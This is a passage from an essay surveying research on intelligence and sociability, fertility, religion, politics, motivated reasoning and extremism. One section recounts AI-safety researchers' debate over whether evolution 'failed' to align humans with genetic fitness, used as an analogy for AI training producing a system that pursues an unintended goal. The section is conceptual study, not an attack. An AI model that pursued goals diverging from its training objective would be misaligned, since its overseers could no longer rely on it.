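If the correlation in the whole population is −0.2, it would be −0.12 in a class of students with 60% of the usual spread in intelligence. Within the top 1% of the population, where the spread is about 31% of normal, it would be only −0.06. Stanek and Ones did not correct for this effect. If their samples typically had three quarters of the usual spread, the correlation of −0.11 between inductive reasoning and sociability would be about −0.15 in the whole population.

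Self-descriptions can also mislead because they depend on whom people compare themselves with. A mathematician who sees friends twice a month may call herself sociable because her colleagues see theirs once. If very able people mostly compare themselves with each other, questionnaires will miss whatever they have in common, including any weaker interest in company. Whether someone has married or had children doesn't depend on such comparisons, so the figures on both from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth are more valuable than its modest size suggests.

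### Callousness and manipulation

Someone whose social drives had faded might become callous as well as solitary. Psychologists call narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy the "dark triad". *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relation between intelligence and any of the three. Results varied considerably between studies, for reasons the analysis mostly couldn't identify, but it found no sign that journals had published studies selectively based on their results.

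The one exception was that intelligent people scored slightly lower on Factor 2 psychopathy, which covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Callousness and lack of remorse belong to Factor 1, so this doesn't show that intelligent people have stronger sympathy. They may just be better at foreseeing trouble.

The tables by Stanek and Ones contain an apparent counterexample, a correlation of 0.13 between inductive reasoning and Machiavellianism in four samples with about 72,000 people. But in a larger set of samples, people who reason well also describe themselves as slightly less manipulative (a correlation of 0.08). These results can't both accurately describe the same tendency, and I expect differences between the questionnaires explain most of the discrepancy.

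Dark-trait scales detect people who exploit others better than they detect people who have stopped caring about others. Manipulating people requires some interest in them, so a scholar who had lost all such interest might score low on Machiavellianism. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that intelligence makes people predatory than against the idea that it makes them indifferent. Sociability and warmth are more relevant to indifference.

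### Which view gains

Kanazawa's and Charlton's views fit the evidence worst. The most able people in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth did not marry less often than the merely very able, and warmth does not fall clearly as general ability rises. We would expect both if high intelligence commonly weakened the ordinary social drives. The small negative correlation between reasoning and sociability gives their views some support, but it is much too small to describe the typical gifted person.

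Survey evidence about what people want weakens Stanovich's and Singer's arguments less, because those arguments don't depend on the drives weakening. A woman can want an evening with her children as much as anyone does and still spend it raising money for strangers. A survey of what people want doesn't measure how often they act against those wants.

The evidence moderately favours Byrnes's view over the claim that drives fade, but it does little to distinguish his view from the cultural one. Most participants grew up in the United States, where people generally admire marriage, professional success and devotion to family. They might value these things because of innate drives or because people around them did.

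Even if the correlation is −0.15, the less favourable estimate, only about 6% of people whose inductive reasoning is three standard deviations above average would be extremely unsociable (at least two standard deviations below average in sociability), compared with 2.3% of the general population.

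## Whether highly intelligent people have fewer children

This section judges values by genetic fitness, so a celibate monk counts as off track even if he is content. The most able participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth valued family highly but had too few children to replace themselves. That study couldn't show whether less able people of the same age had more. Studies of whole generations can, and their results differ for women and men.

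The number of children someone has is only a rough measure of fitness. Intelligent parents might have fewer children but raise them so well that they have as many grandchildren as anyone else. *Intelligence and childlessness* (Kanazawa, 2014) mentions a Dutch study that tested this idea. People from small families were more desirable as partners, but they also had fewer children, so their parents had fewer grandchildren.

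### Wanting children at 23 and having them by 47

Kanazawa's own evidence comes from the National Child Development Study, which set out to follow everyone born in Britain during one week in March 1958. The children took eleven mental tests between the ages of 7 and 16. At 23 they told interviewers whether they intended to have children, and at 47 whether they had any. About one in six women and one in five men had none.

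At 23, women who planned to remain childless had an average childhood IQ of 105.5, compared with 99.9 for those who wanted children or already had them. The figures for men were 104.4 and 100.0. At 47, childless women still had a higher average than mothers, 105.3 to 101.7. Among men, fathers averaged less than a point higher than childless men, a difference that could easily be chance.

Kanazawa's equation for women predicts that 15% of those with an IQ of 100 will remain childless, 20% at 115 and 31% at 145. The last figure is an extrapolation, since only about four of the 2,654 women in this analysis would have had IQs above 145. Even if that figure is right, more than two thirds of women with an IQ of 145 would become mothers.

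Wanting children at 23 was only weakly correlated with later having them (0.27 for women and 0.16 for men). The link between IQ and wanting children is also uncertain. When Kanazawa adjusted for earnings, religion and family background as well as education, the link became weak among women and disappeared among men, although missing answers had also cut the sample by more than half.

Kanazawa explains the results by classifying voluntary childlessness as evolutionarily novel. But he also describes having children as the most evolutionarily familiar value, and his theory at that time held that intelligence has no effect on familiar values. Whether someone wants children is a yes-or-no question, so intelligence can't change the likelihood of one answer without changing the likelihood of the other.

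A more ordinary explanation is that intelligent women had better careers, which having children would have put at risk. Kanazawa doubts this because the effect among women remained after he adjusted for education and for earnings at 23. But in this sample, earnings at 23 correlated only 0.05 with earnings at 33, so they are a poor measure of anyone's career. When he used average lifetime earnings instead, the effect of IQ on women's childlessness was no longer statistically significant. He attributes this to childless women having more time to earn, which is plausible but doesn't rule out the career explanation.

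### Conscripts in Sweden and Norway

People drop out of long surveys, and those of low ability drop out fastest. Only 55% of the original British group took part in every round, and those who dropped out had scored about six points lower as children. Government registers avoid most of this problem.

Sweden used to require all young men to take military tests, usually between 18 and 20. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, linked the results to birth records for 779,146 men, nearly all of whom had reached 50. Men in the lowest of nine IQ bands had 1.41 children on average, compared with 1.80 for the whole population. The bands above the median all had between 1.87 and 1.89. The number of children therefore rose with IQ up to about the average score and barely changed above that.

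Kolk and Barclay also compared full brothers, to control for family background. The table shows how many more or fewer children men in four of the bands had than men in the middle band.

| IQ band | Difference in number of children, comparing brothers |
|---|---|
| Below 76 | −0.56 |
| 81–89 | −0.12 |
| 111–119 | +0.06 |
| Above 126 | +0.09 |

Most of the difference comes from men with very low scores, who were about twice as likely as men of median IQ to have no children. Some of them probably had illnesses or disabilities that lowered both their scores and their chances of finding a partner, and comparing brothers doesn't correct for that. The highest-scoring men in the table are more relevant here, and their results don't suggest that ability reduces the number of children men have.

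It also provides little evidence about people with IQs of 145. The top band contains about 4% of men, and roughly one in thirty of those would score above 145. If they had all been childless, the band's average would have been only about 0.06 children lower.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found much the same in Norway, using registers of 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981. Higher-scoring men started having children later but ended up with more. Low-scoring men more often had none, but those who already had two or more were more likely than other fathers to have another. The relationship did not reverse over this period, even as the average number of children a man had by 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5, contraception became easier to get, abortion became legal and far more women took paid work.

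Findings depend heavily on the age at which researchers count the children. Swedish fathers in the lowest-scoring band had their first child at 27.6 on average, and those in the highest at 31. Before 30, low-scoring men had twice as many children as men in the highest bands, so a study that counted children at that age would have reached the opposite conclusion. An often-cited American study from Wisconsin, which found that intelligence lowered fertility, counted children when the parents were 35. *Identification of Child Penalties* (2026) reports a similar pattern of delay in Germany, where mothers and fathers who had their first child later scored higher on tests of speed, word recall and verbal fluency, though they took the tests after becoming parents.

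### Separating ability from schooling and family

The longer schooling of intelligent people could delay or prevent parenthood even if intelligence itself had no effect. Findings differ on how much schooling matters. The Wisconsin researchers found that schooling accounted for the whole effect of intelligence, and an analysis of Project Talent found that both mattered but schooling mattered more. In Kanazawa's British data, schooling had no clear effect after he controlled for IQ. Kolk and Barclay found that higher-scoring Swedish men had more children at every level of education.

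Bratsberg and Rogeberg chose not to compare people with the same schooling because such comparisons can mislead. Suppose most intelligent boys in a district go to university, and the few who don't are those who want to take over the family farm and have many children. Among men who left school early, the most intelligent would then have the largest families, even if intelligence had no effect on family size.

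Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a polygenic score for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. The score adds up the small effects of a very large number of genetic variants associated with longer schooling. Women had 0.084 fewer children, and men 0.054 fewer, for each additional standard deviation in their score.

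Schooling explained only part of this. Among women whose education was on record, the effect of the genetic score was 0.097 fewer children before adjusting for schooling and 0.071 fewer afterwards. Among men, adjusting for schooling made the effect of the score slightly larger. Each extra year of a man's schooling went with 0.011 more children, although a stronger genetic tendency towards education went with fewer.

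This looks like better evidence for drift than the conscript studies, but the score is a weak measure of intelligence. It accounts for 3.7% of the variation in schooling, and a difference of one standard deviation in the score corresponds to 3.8 IQ points. Kong and colleagues suspect that it also reflects long-term planning and willingness to wait for rewards. The timing of the births fits this explanation. The score has no relation to the number of children if one leaves out those born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger. After 30, women with high scores had more children than other women. These women seem to have avoided having babies very young rather than lost interest in having them.

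Kramarz, Nordström Skans and Rosenqvist (2019), in *Skills, education and fertility*, compared Swedish twins and siblings. More skilled and educated women had fewer children on average, but this difference largely disappeared among women from the same family. Among men, skills and education were almost unrelated to number of children in the population as a whole, but within families the more skilled and educated men had more children.

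IQ and number of children can be related within families even if they are uncorrelated in the population, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in farming families, sons with an IQ of 90 average 1.7 children and sons with an IQ of 100 average 1.9. In professional families, where small families are customary, sons with an IQ of 110 average 1.6 and sons with an IQ of 120 average 1.8. If the four groups are the same size, the correlation between IQ and number of children across all the sons is zero, yet in both kinds of family, a brother with an IQ ten points higher has on average 0.2 more children.

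Comparisons between siblings are better evidence of whether reasoning ability weakens a person's wish for children than comparisons across the whole population, because they control for family customs. Natural selection, however, depends on the whole population, including the differences between families.

### Why the results vary by sex, country and period

Studies usually find that education is more strongly linked to having fewer children among women than among men. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women, and it lists similar results from Norway, Finland, Sweden and the United States. Pregnancy and childcare interrupt women's careers more than men's, and a good career makes a man more attractive as a partner. Kanazawa looked for the second effect in Britain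 and found that intelligent men were more likely to be married at 47, but did not find that they had married more often. There are exceptions. In the Wisconsin data, more educated men and women both had fewer children, but a genetic tendency towards education went with fewer children only among men.

The conscript studies provide no evidence about women, because the armed forces rarely or never tested them. This is a serious gap, since most studies of both sexes find that the negative relationship between intelligence and number of children is stronger in women.

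The relationship also varies by time and place. According to Kolk and Barclay's review, most American studies found no clear relationship between intelligence and fertility among people born early in the twentieth century, and a small to moderate negative one among those born later. In Sweden, educated women used to have fewer children than other women, but they no longer do. Kolk and Barclay suggest that educated people adopted small families first and others followed. Nearly everyone in Sweden now wants two or three children, and successful people can more easily find a partner and afford to raise children.

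On this account, intelligence mostly helps people have the number of children they already want. It lowers fitness where clever people want one child or none, and raises it where they want three and other people struggle to have one. If reasoning itself tended to weaken the wish for children, we would expect a similar effect in both sexes and in most rich countries. The variation between sexes and countries fits the cultural view better, and is also compatible with Byrnes's.

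### How strongly selection acts on intelligence

Researchers can summarise the relationship in one number, the selection differential:

S = cov(z, w) / mean(w)

Here z is a person's IQ and w is their number of children. The covariance, cov(z, w), is the average across people of their IQ minus the mean IQ, multiplied by their number of children minus the mean number of children. S is the change in average IQ if we count each person once for every child they have, instead of once each.

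Suppose three groups of equal size have mean IQs of 85, 100 and 115 and average 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 children per person. The overall mean is 1.8 children. The first group is 15 points below the mean IQ and 0.2 above the mean number of children, so the product of its deviations is −3. The product is also −3 for the third group and 0 for the middle group. The covariance is the average of the three products, −2, so S = −2/1.8, or about −1.1 IQ points. Weighting each group's IQ by its number of children gives the same result, since (85 × 2.0 + 100 × 1.8 + 115 × 1.6)/5.4 = 98.9, which is 1.1 points below the overall mean of 100. If the first and third groups swapped numbers of children, S would be about +1.1.

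The average IQ of the next generation will change by less than S, because children inherit only part of their parents' difference from the average. If that part (the heritability) is one half, an S of −1.1 in both parents lowers the average by about 0.55 points. If S is −1.1 among mothers and +0.5 among fathers, the average for parents is −0.3 and the change is about −0.15. Upbringing, schooling and nutrition can easily have larger effects than this.

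For Norwegian men born from 1950 to 1971, Bratsberg and Rogeberg found a difference of about +0.5 IQ points between the two ways of averaging. Kolk and Barclay's figures imply roughly +0.6 for Swedish men. In Iceland, Kong and colleagues estimated that selection on their score was lowering IQ by 0.038 points per decade. They extrapolated to 0.30 points per decade by assuming that genes they hadn't identified behave the same way. Over much of the twentieth century, changes in people's surroundings raised average test scores in other countries by about 3 points per decade, which is ten times the larger Icelandic estimate and in the opposite direction.

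S also omits the timing of births. In a growing population, people who have children early leave more descendants. With 2.84 children per couple, about the Icelandic average, a line of descent grows by a factor of 1.42 each generation. Over 150 years it grows about 8.2-fold if generations last 25 years, but only 5.8-fold if they last 30. With 1.8 children per couple, each generation is 0.9 times the size of the last, so over 150 years a line with 25-year generations shrinks to 53% of its original size and one with 30-year generations to 59%. Late parenthood among intelligent people therefore reduced their fitness in Iceland but may slightly increase it in countries where the population is shrinking.

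The selection differential can be near zero even if the most intelligent people have unusually few children. If everyone with an IQ above 145 had no children, S would fall by less than 0.1 points, because there are so few of them. The drift that bhauth suspects of limiting human intelligence could be common at that level without showing up in any of these national figures.

### Did evolution fail with people?

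AI safety researchers have debated what it means that people choose to have small families, because some of them see natural selection as a precedent for training a machine to pursue one goal and getting a machine that pursues a different one.

Nate Soares, one of these researchers, argues that people knowingly trade genetic fitness for other things they value. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that serves your genes better. Soares expects you to refuse, even if the change wouldn't make you any less attractive to potential mates. A person whose real goal was genetic fitness would accept at once. Soares grants that people love their children, but he doubts that they care whether those children have genomes.

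Jacob Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that only the result of people's choices matters, not what they think about while choosing. There are more than 10,000 times as many humans as expected for a typical great ape species. If intelligence regularly turned animals against reproduction, Cannell argues, we might have found the ruins of species that died out this way, and we haven't. A species can survive even if many individuals don't reproduce. If too many people had no children, genes that make people consciously want descendants would become more common.

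One reader objected that natural selection favours genes only for increasing their share of the population, which can rise even as their numbers fall. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 carry a gene that makes life harder for everyone but gives its carriers an advantage. Carriers leave 0.99 descendants each and everyone else leaves 0.90. The next generation has 99 carriers in a population of 909. The gene's share has risen from 10% to 10.9%, so selection favours it. If this continued, it could drive the species to extinction. Cannell answered that a measure by which extinction counts as a victory can't be what we mean by evolutionary success, and that competition between groups and species restrains such genes.

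Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI, questions whether evolution had a goal that people could fail to meet. Selection favours particular traits in particular conditions, and it may favour the opposite traits later. For instance, bacteria may gain from producing a toxin and its antidote at one time and from not producing them at another. Sotala sees "fitness" as a loose summary of many such episodes. Evolution gave people a collection of motives, some aimed directly at having children and others, such as the urge to make art, only distantly connected to it. People still have those motives, and most people still want children. One reply to Sotala is that selection for long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat is selection for fitness, described in more detail.

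Much of this disagreement is about words. All sides accept that humans are very numerous, that they don't consciously aim to maximise their descendants, and that they use contraception. Whether this is a success depends on whether we count people or shares of the gene pool, and on whether we judge the species or its members. Sotala's doubt about calling fitness a target is also mostly a matter of definition, so birth statistics couldn't settle it.

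Part of the disagreement between Soares and Cannell is factual. Soares is right that people regularly give up chances to have more children when they understand the consequences, and Cannell is right that this has not yet made humans scarce. The absence of ruins, which Cannell also cites, is weaker evidence, because we know of no other species that developed an advanced culture and so have only one case to judge from. Reliable contraception has existed for a tiny part of human history, so it is too early to say whether present birth rates will last or whether people who want large families will gradually replace the rest.

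Hardly any of the dispute concerns differences in intelligence between people. Soares's offer would be as unwelcome to someone with an IQ of 85 as to someone with an IQ of 145, and Cannell compares humans with other apes. Readers of Cannell's essay did discuss such differences, arguing that intelligent, educated women have fewer children because they have more to give up, and that people with the most control over their fertility choose to reduce it. The British evidence partly supports their argument for women. The Swedish and Norwegian registers contradict it for men, since men with above-average scores had at least as much control as anyone else and still had slightly more children.

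## How intelligence relates to religion, political ideology and extremism

Charlton's "clever sillies" go wrong mainly in their beliefs, so the evidence here comes from surveys rather than birth registers. Surveys bear on two questions that people often confuse, whether more intelligent people hold different religious and political views and whether they are more prone than others to become fanatical about the views they hold. The answers could differ, because a group might hold unusual opinions lightly or ordinary ones fanatically. Beliefs are "on track" here if they still serve people's innate drives. Violent movements also fail by the standard of decency, whatever drives they serve.

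### Religious belief

Kanazawa's evidence in *Why liberals and atheists are more intelligent* comes largely from an American survey that has followed the same people since 1994, when they were teenagers. The survey estimated their IQ from a picture-vocabulary test, according to National Geographic's *Liberals, Atheists Are More Highly Evolved?* Memory Key's *Intelligent people have 'unnatural' preferences and values* reports that those who as young adults called themselves "not at all religious" had an average IQ of 103, while those who called themselves "very religious" averaged 97. If scores vary as much as usual within each group, a random person from the "not at all religious" group would outscore a random person from the "very religious" group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

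Other researchers have found much the same. The psychologist Miron Zuckerman and two colleagues pooled 63 studies in *The relation between intelligence and religiosity* (2013) and found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and religious belief among college students and other adults. An update with 83 studies, *The Negative Intelligence–Religiosity Relation* (2019), put it between −0.20 and −0.23 and found no sign that education accounted for it. Dürlinger and Pietschnig (2022), in *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations*, found a weaker correlation of −0.14 across 105 samples with about 201,000 people. Their figure includes schoolchildren, whose parents mostly choose their religion and among whom the correlation was only −0.04. It also includes studies that used school grades instead of an intelligence test, which found almost no correlation.

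Intelligence and religiosity are negatively correlated under most methods of analysis. Dürlinger and Pietschnig analysed their data in 192 defensible ways, and 135 of these gave a statistically significant negative correlation while none gave a significant positive one. For belief alone, they estimated a correlation of −0.17. At that correlation, people with an IQ of 145 would be about half a standard deviation less religious than average, and about 30% of them would still be more religious than the average person. With Zuckerman's estimate of −0.24, that share would be 23%. Zuckerman told PsyPost in *Meta-analysis of 83 studies produces very strong evidence for a negative relationship* that the evidence for the link is very strong but the effect is small.

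The link between intelligence and religiosity also varies a good deal from sample to sample. Given the variation Dürlinger and Pietschnig report, a new, similar study could find a correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.1. One of the few large samples with a positive correlation (0.07) consisted of 2,322 older people in Malaysia, but they took a dementia screening test, which measures high ability poorly. Most of the research comes from Western countries, where educated people have been becoming less religious for generations.

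Zuckerman's team suggested three explanations for why more intelligent people tend to be less religious. They may conform less, they may think more analytically, or they may already get from their own abilities some of what religion offers, such as a sense of control. If nonconformity were the whole explanation, the correlation ought to reverse in mostly atheist countries, where a nonconformist would be a believer. The third explanation doesn't imply weaker drives, since people who get a sense of control from their own abilities still want it as much as anyone.

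### Political opinions

The gap in Kanazawa's data is wider for politics. Young adults who called themselves "very liberal" had an average IQ of 106, against 95 for the "very conservative", but most people were somewhere between these two ends of the scale. A vocabulary test favours people who read a lot, and they may pick up liberal opinions from what they read.

"Liberal" covers several kinds of opinion, and intelligence relates to them differently. Emma Onraet and colleagues pooled 67 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes, including authoritarianism and social conservatism. But a 2022 meta-analysis by Alexander Jedinger and Axel Burger found that people with higher ability were slightly more conservative on economic questions such as taxes and redistribution, with a correlation of 0.07. This is a problem for Kanazawa, who defines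 liberalism partly as a willingness to spend one's own resources on unrelated strangers. By that definition, support for redistribution is a strongly liberal opinion, and intelligent people are if anything slightly less likely to hold it.

Tobias Edwards and colleagues (2024) compared siblings to test whether intelligence itself affects political views. According to ZME Science, the study included 82 pairs of biological siblings, 96 pairs of adopted siblings, and 35 pairs with one of each. Everyone took an IQ test and gave a DNA sample, from which the researchers calculated polygenic scores for cognitive performance and for education. The sibling with the higher IQ or polygenic score tended to be more liberal, most clearly on social questions and in rejecting authoritarianism.

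Biological siblings are especially useful because each receives a random half of each parent's genes, so their parents' income or church can't explain why one of two sisters has a higher genetic score. But there were only 82 such pairs, and even with all 213 pairs, chance alone could easily move a correlation by 0.13 in either direction. Edwards himself told PsyPost, in *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*, that some of the variants may influence politics other than through intelligence. The more intelligent sister may instead have picked up her politics from lecturers at a selective university.

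### Whether atheists and liberals have left their drives behind

Religion satisfies several innate drives, though neither belief in God nor conservatism is itself one. A congregation offers company and approval, and a believer can feel that someone admirable is always watching. If atheists had lost those drives, they should have lost interest in company and approval, but the personality data show very little loss of interest in either.

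Intelligence correlates more weakly with religious behaviour (−0.09) than with belief, which suggests that intelligent people doubt religious doctrine more readily than they stop taking part in religious life. Dürlinger and Pietschnig (2026) found a stronger version of this pattern among Catholics, with correlations of −0.09 for belief and 0.04 for behaviour. These correlations are tiny, but we would expect this pattern if reasoning undermined certain factual claims without changing how much people like choirs, christenings and their neighbours.

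Atheism looks more like drift when judged by genetic fitness, because religious people in most rich countries have more children. Political liberalism is harder to classify. Compassion for strangers uses the same sympathy people feel for friends, and loyalty to one's nation uses the same attachment people feel to their group. Someone who moves from one to the other has changed which drive influences their vote more.

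A creed that served no innate drive would be better evidence of drift, but nothing in these surveys resembles one. The results fit both the cultural view and Byrnes's, in which intelligent people adopt the beliefs of the educated people around them. Neither view has yet passed a demanding test here, which would require data from places where the most admired scholars are devout.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

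The second question is whether intelligent people are better at defending whatever they already believe. The legal scholar Dan Kahan thought so, and tested the idea with an ingenious puzzle. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a set of arithmetic and probability questions to measure their numeracy, which is skill and care in reasoning with numbers. Each person then saw the results of an invented study. For some it concerned a cream for skin rashes, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. One version of the gun table, with figures that Yu and Opfer (2024) reprint in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, looked like this:

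| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed guns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities with no ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (84%), so cities with a ban did better. Most people look along the top row, see that 223 is much larger than 75, and wrongly conclude that the ban increased crime. Others reach the same conclusion by comparing 223 with 107 in the first column. Kahan's team chose the numbers so that either shortcut would give the wrong answer. Half the participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the correct conclusion was that cities with a ban did worse. The skin-cream tables used the same four numbers, with rashes in place of crime.

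Overall, 59% of answers to the puzzle were wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better regardless of which conclusion was correct. About 75% of the most numerate tenth got that version right, but only 57% of the most numerate tenth got the gun ban version right.

Liberals mostly expect gun bans to reduce crime, and conservatives mostly expect the opposite. People were more likely to read the table correctly when the data favoured their side than when it contradicted it, and this difference was larger among people with higher numeracy scores. It was 25 percentage points among those who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly.

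Kahan's explanation is that skill with numbers makes a difference only when a person has a motive to use it. A numerate liberal glances at the table above, takes the shortcut and concludes that the ban increased crime. She doesn't like that result, so she looks again, works out the percentages and finds the right answer. A less numerate liberal dislikes the result just as much but can't find the mistake. With the headings swapped, the shortcut leads both of them to the answer they hoped for, so neither looks again.

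Kahan also explained why people have that motive. An ordinary citizen's opinion about gun laws has no noticeable effect on crime, but she could lose her friends' trust if she holds the wrong one. It therefore makes sense for her to believe what her friends believe, though this isn't good for the country. He stressed that this happens only on the few subjects that have come to signal group membership, and not on subjects like antibiotics. His account is very close to Byrnes's, with Approval Reward supplying the motive and intelligence the means.

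### Other attempts to find the effect

The effect of numeracy on bias was uncertain even in the original data. The 20-point increase, from 25 to 45, had a margin of error of 16 points, so it could have been as small as 4 points. Most researchers who later looked for the effect did not find it.

Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017) that people were biased, but not that numerate people were more so. Kahan objected in an email that Andrew Gelman's statistics blog published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He said the new study differed from the original in design, sample size and range of numeracy and political opinion, so calling it a failed replication was misleading. His complaint was reasonable, since a sample with few highly numerate conservatives can't show much about them.

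Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) retested Kahan's result in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, from a panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. Each person saw a table on one of five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it favoured their side, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the result was welcome or not. On gun control, the less numerate half showed a bias of 19 points and the more numerate half a bias of 2 points, the opposite of Kahan's result. Only about 470 people saw that table, so the reversal may be chance, but the combined result for all five topics is much more precise. The researchers also counted one earlier independent team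 that had reproduced Kahan's effect, six that had failed to and three that had mixed results.

Two later studies complicate this but don't restore support for the original claim. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 Americans and found no extra bias among numerate people when they classified participants by party and ideology, but did find it when they classified them by what they had said beforehand about gun control. The second result could reflect either bias or good sense. A doctor who reads that aspirin causes broken legs should check the figures more carefully than if she had read that it relieves headaches. A numerate person who checks surprising results and accepts expected ones would behave just as Kahan describes, even if she didn't care what her friends think.

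In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked British participants about invented data on whether Muslim prayer rooms increase support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced ideology-consistent bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People seem to rely on their politics when the evidence is hard to read, and to accept an unwelcome answer more readily when it is easy to see.

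Research on news headlines is less settled. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) combined about 256,000 true-or-false judgments of headlines by 11,561 Americans. Analytical thinkers, as measured by a short test of questions with tempting wrong answers, were considerably better at telling true headlines from false ones, but also more inclined to believe headlines that suited their party. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) found this link between analytical thinking and party bias only for serious news about policy, where arguments matter most. But in *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) tested 504 people in Britain and thought any relationship was probably small. They also thought that on political topics, reflective people were more likely to be less biased than more biased.

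### One-sided thinking

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West told American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78% said yes. Other students read that the dangerous car was an American Ford, and that Germany was considering a ban. Only about 51% of them thought Germany should ban it. Students with high SAT scores favoured their own country just as much as students with low scores.

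Stanovich did not expect to find that favouring one's own side was hardly related to intelligence. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023), he and Maggie Toplak recall that almost every other error of reasoning they studied was less common among intelligent people, and less common still among those who said they were willing to consider opposing evidence. Yet even people who sincerely described themselves as open-minded favoured their own side as much as anyone. The narrow range of ability among university students can't easily explain the weak relationship with intelligence, because it should have hidden the relationship between intelligence and the other errors too.

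The result is a problem for the view that reasoning frees people from their drives. Group loyalty is one of the most powerful things a person might want to reason their way out of, and on this evidence high intelligence barely helps. The result doesn't support Charlton either. If intelligent people were more easily captured by an ideology, they should be more one-sided than others, and mostly they are not. They can, however, produce better arguments, which may make them more persuasive advocates for whichever side they are on.

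### Engineers among violent Islamists

The best-known study of education and violent extremism is *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog. They collected biographical details of almost 500 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. The members were far better educated than their countrymen, and about 45% of those whose university subject was known had studied engineering, three to four times the share expected from engineering's popularity among students.

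The overrepresentation of engineers doesn't show that clever people are at special risk, even though engineering degrees are hard to get into in many of these countries. If strong reasoners were prone to follow arguments to violent conclusions, mathematicians and philosophers should be at least as common as engineers, and it shouldn't matter much whether the arguments came from the left or the right. But Gambetta and Hertog found hardly any engineers in violent left-wing groups, which attracted students of the humanities and social sciences.

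The first explanation they considered is blocked careers. From the 1970s, countries such as Egypt trained many more engineers than their economies could employ, and ambitious young men who had been promised a place in the elite ended up driving taxis. The Saudi case supports this explanation, because oil money kept the country's engineers in work and they were not unusually common among its militants. But engineers were also over-represented among the graduates who joined Islamist groups in Western countries, where their job prospects were better.

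The second explanation is personality. In surveys of European graduates, Gambetta and Hertog found that male engineers scored relatively high on several traits that go with right-wing extremism, including a dislike of ambiguity and a preference for firm boundaries between their own group and outsiders. Personality explains the difference between left and right, which frustration alone does not, but it can't explain Saudi Arabia.

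The third explanation is that recruiters want people who can build bombs, but left-wing groups also needed bombs and managed with very few engineers. Gambetta and Hertog also found little sign that Islamist groups reserved technical work for engineers or sought them out for it. Recruiters who fear informers care more about loyalty than qualifications. Gambetta and Hertog's own explanation combines frustrated ambition with personality. This seems right, although the personality data come from ordinary Europeans, not militants. Neither factor requires high intelligence, though the frustration does require a strong desire for status.

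### The scientists of Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is a harder case. In March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The chemist who made the sarin, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Of the five men who released it, one was a heart surgeon and three had studied physics. One of the three, Kenichi Hirose, had graduated at the top of his class and turned down a job at an electronics company to join the sect.

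Blocked careers can't explain why scientists like these joined Aum. Recruiters' preferences explain more here than they do for Islamist groups, because Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted advanced weapons and gave his scientists laboratories and money. But most of the scientists had joined earlier, for meditation and the promise of enlightenment, and most of the sect's roughly 10,000 Japanese members were not scientists. We know the scientists' names because sarin is difficult to make, and a sect without chemists would have had to kill people in a way that drew less attention.

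### Why famous cases mislead

Cases of highly intelligent extremists can mislead, because they would occur even if high intelligence made people less likely to become extremists. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 2.3 million have IQs above 130. If one in 20,000 of these highly intelligent adults joins a violent movement, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else, the movements will have 115 highly intelligent members and 9,770 others.

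Journalists would rather write about a murderous surgeon than a murderous van driver. If they profile half of the highly intelligent members and one in 200 of the rest, the public will read about 57 highly intelligent fanatics and 49 others. More than half of the fanatics people have heard of will be highly intelligent, even though high intelligence halved the risk of becoming one.

Leaders are a similarly misleading sample. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, and they averaged about 128. Julius Streicher, who published the crudest antisemitic newspaper in the country, had the lowest score, at 106. But ministers and central bankers tend to be clever in any government, so these scores are little help in explaining what drew millions of Germans to the party.

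To estimate the risk, we need to compare the share of highly intelligent people among all members, including those nobody profiled, with their share of the population. Suppose a complete survey of the invented country's movements found that 10% of members had IQs above 130. About 2.3% of the population has an IQ that high, so membership would be about 4.3 times as common among such people as in the whole population. That would be an important discovery, but if one adult in 10,000 belonged to a violent movement, the risk for a highly intelligent person would still be only about one in 2,300. Nobody has carried out such a survey. Gambetta and Hertog's comparison of engineers with other graduates avoids some of the bias from counting only profiled members, since a physicist or a lawyer would have attracted as much attention as an engineer, but it measures the effect of field of study rather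 than IQ.

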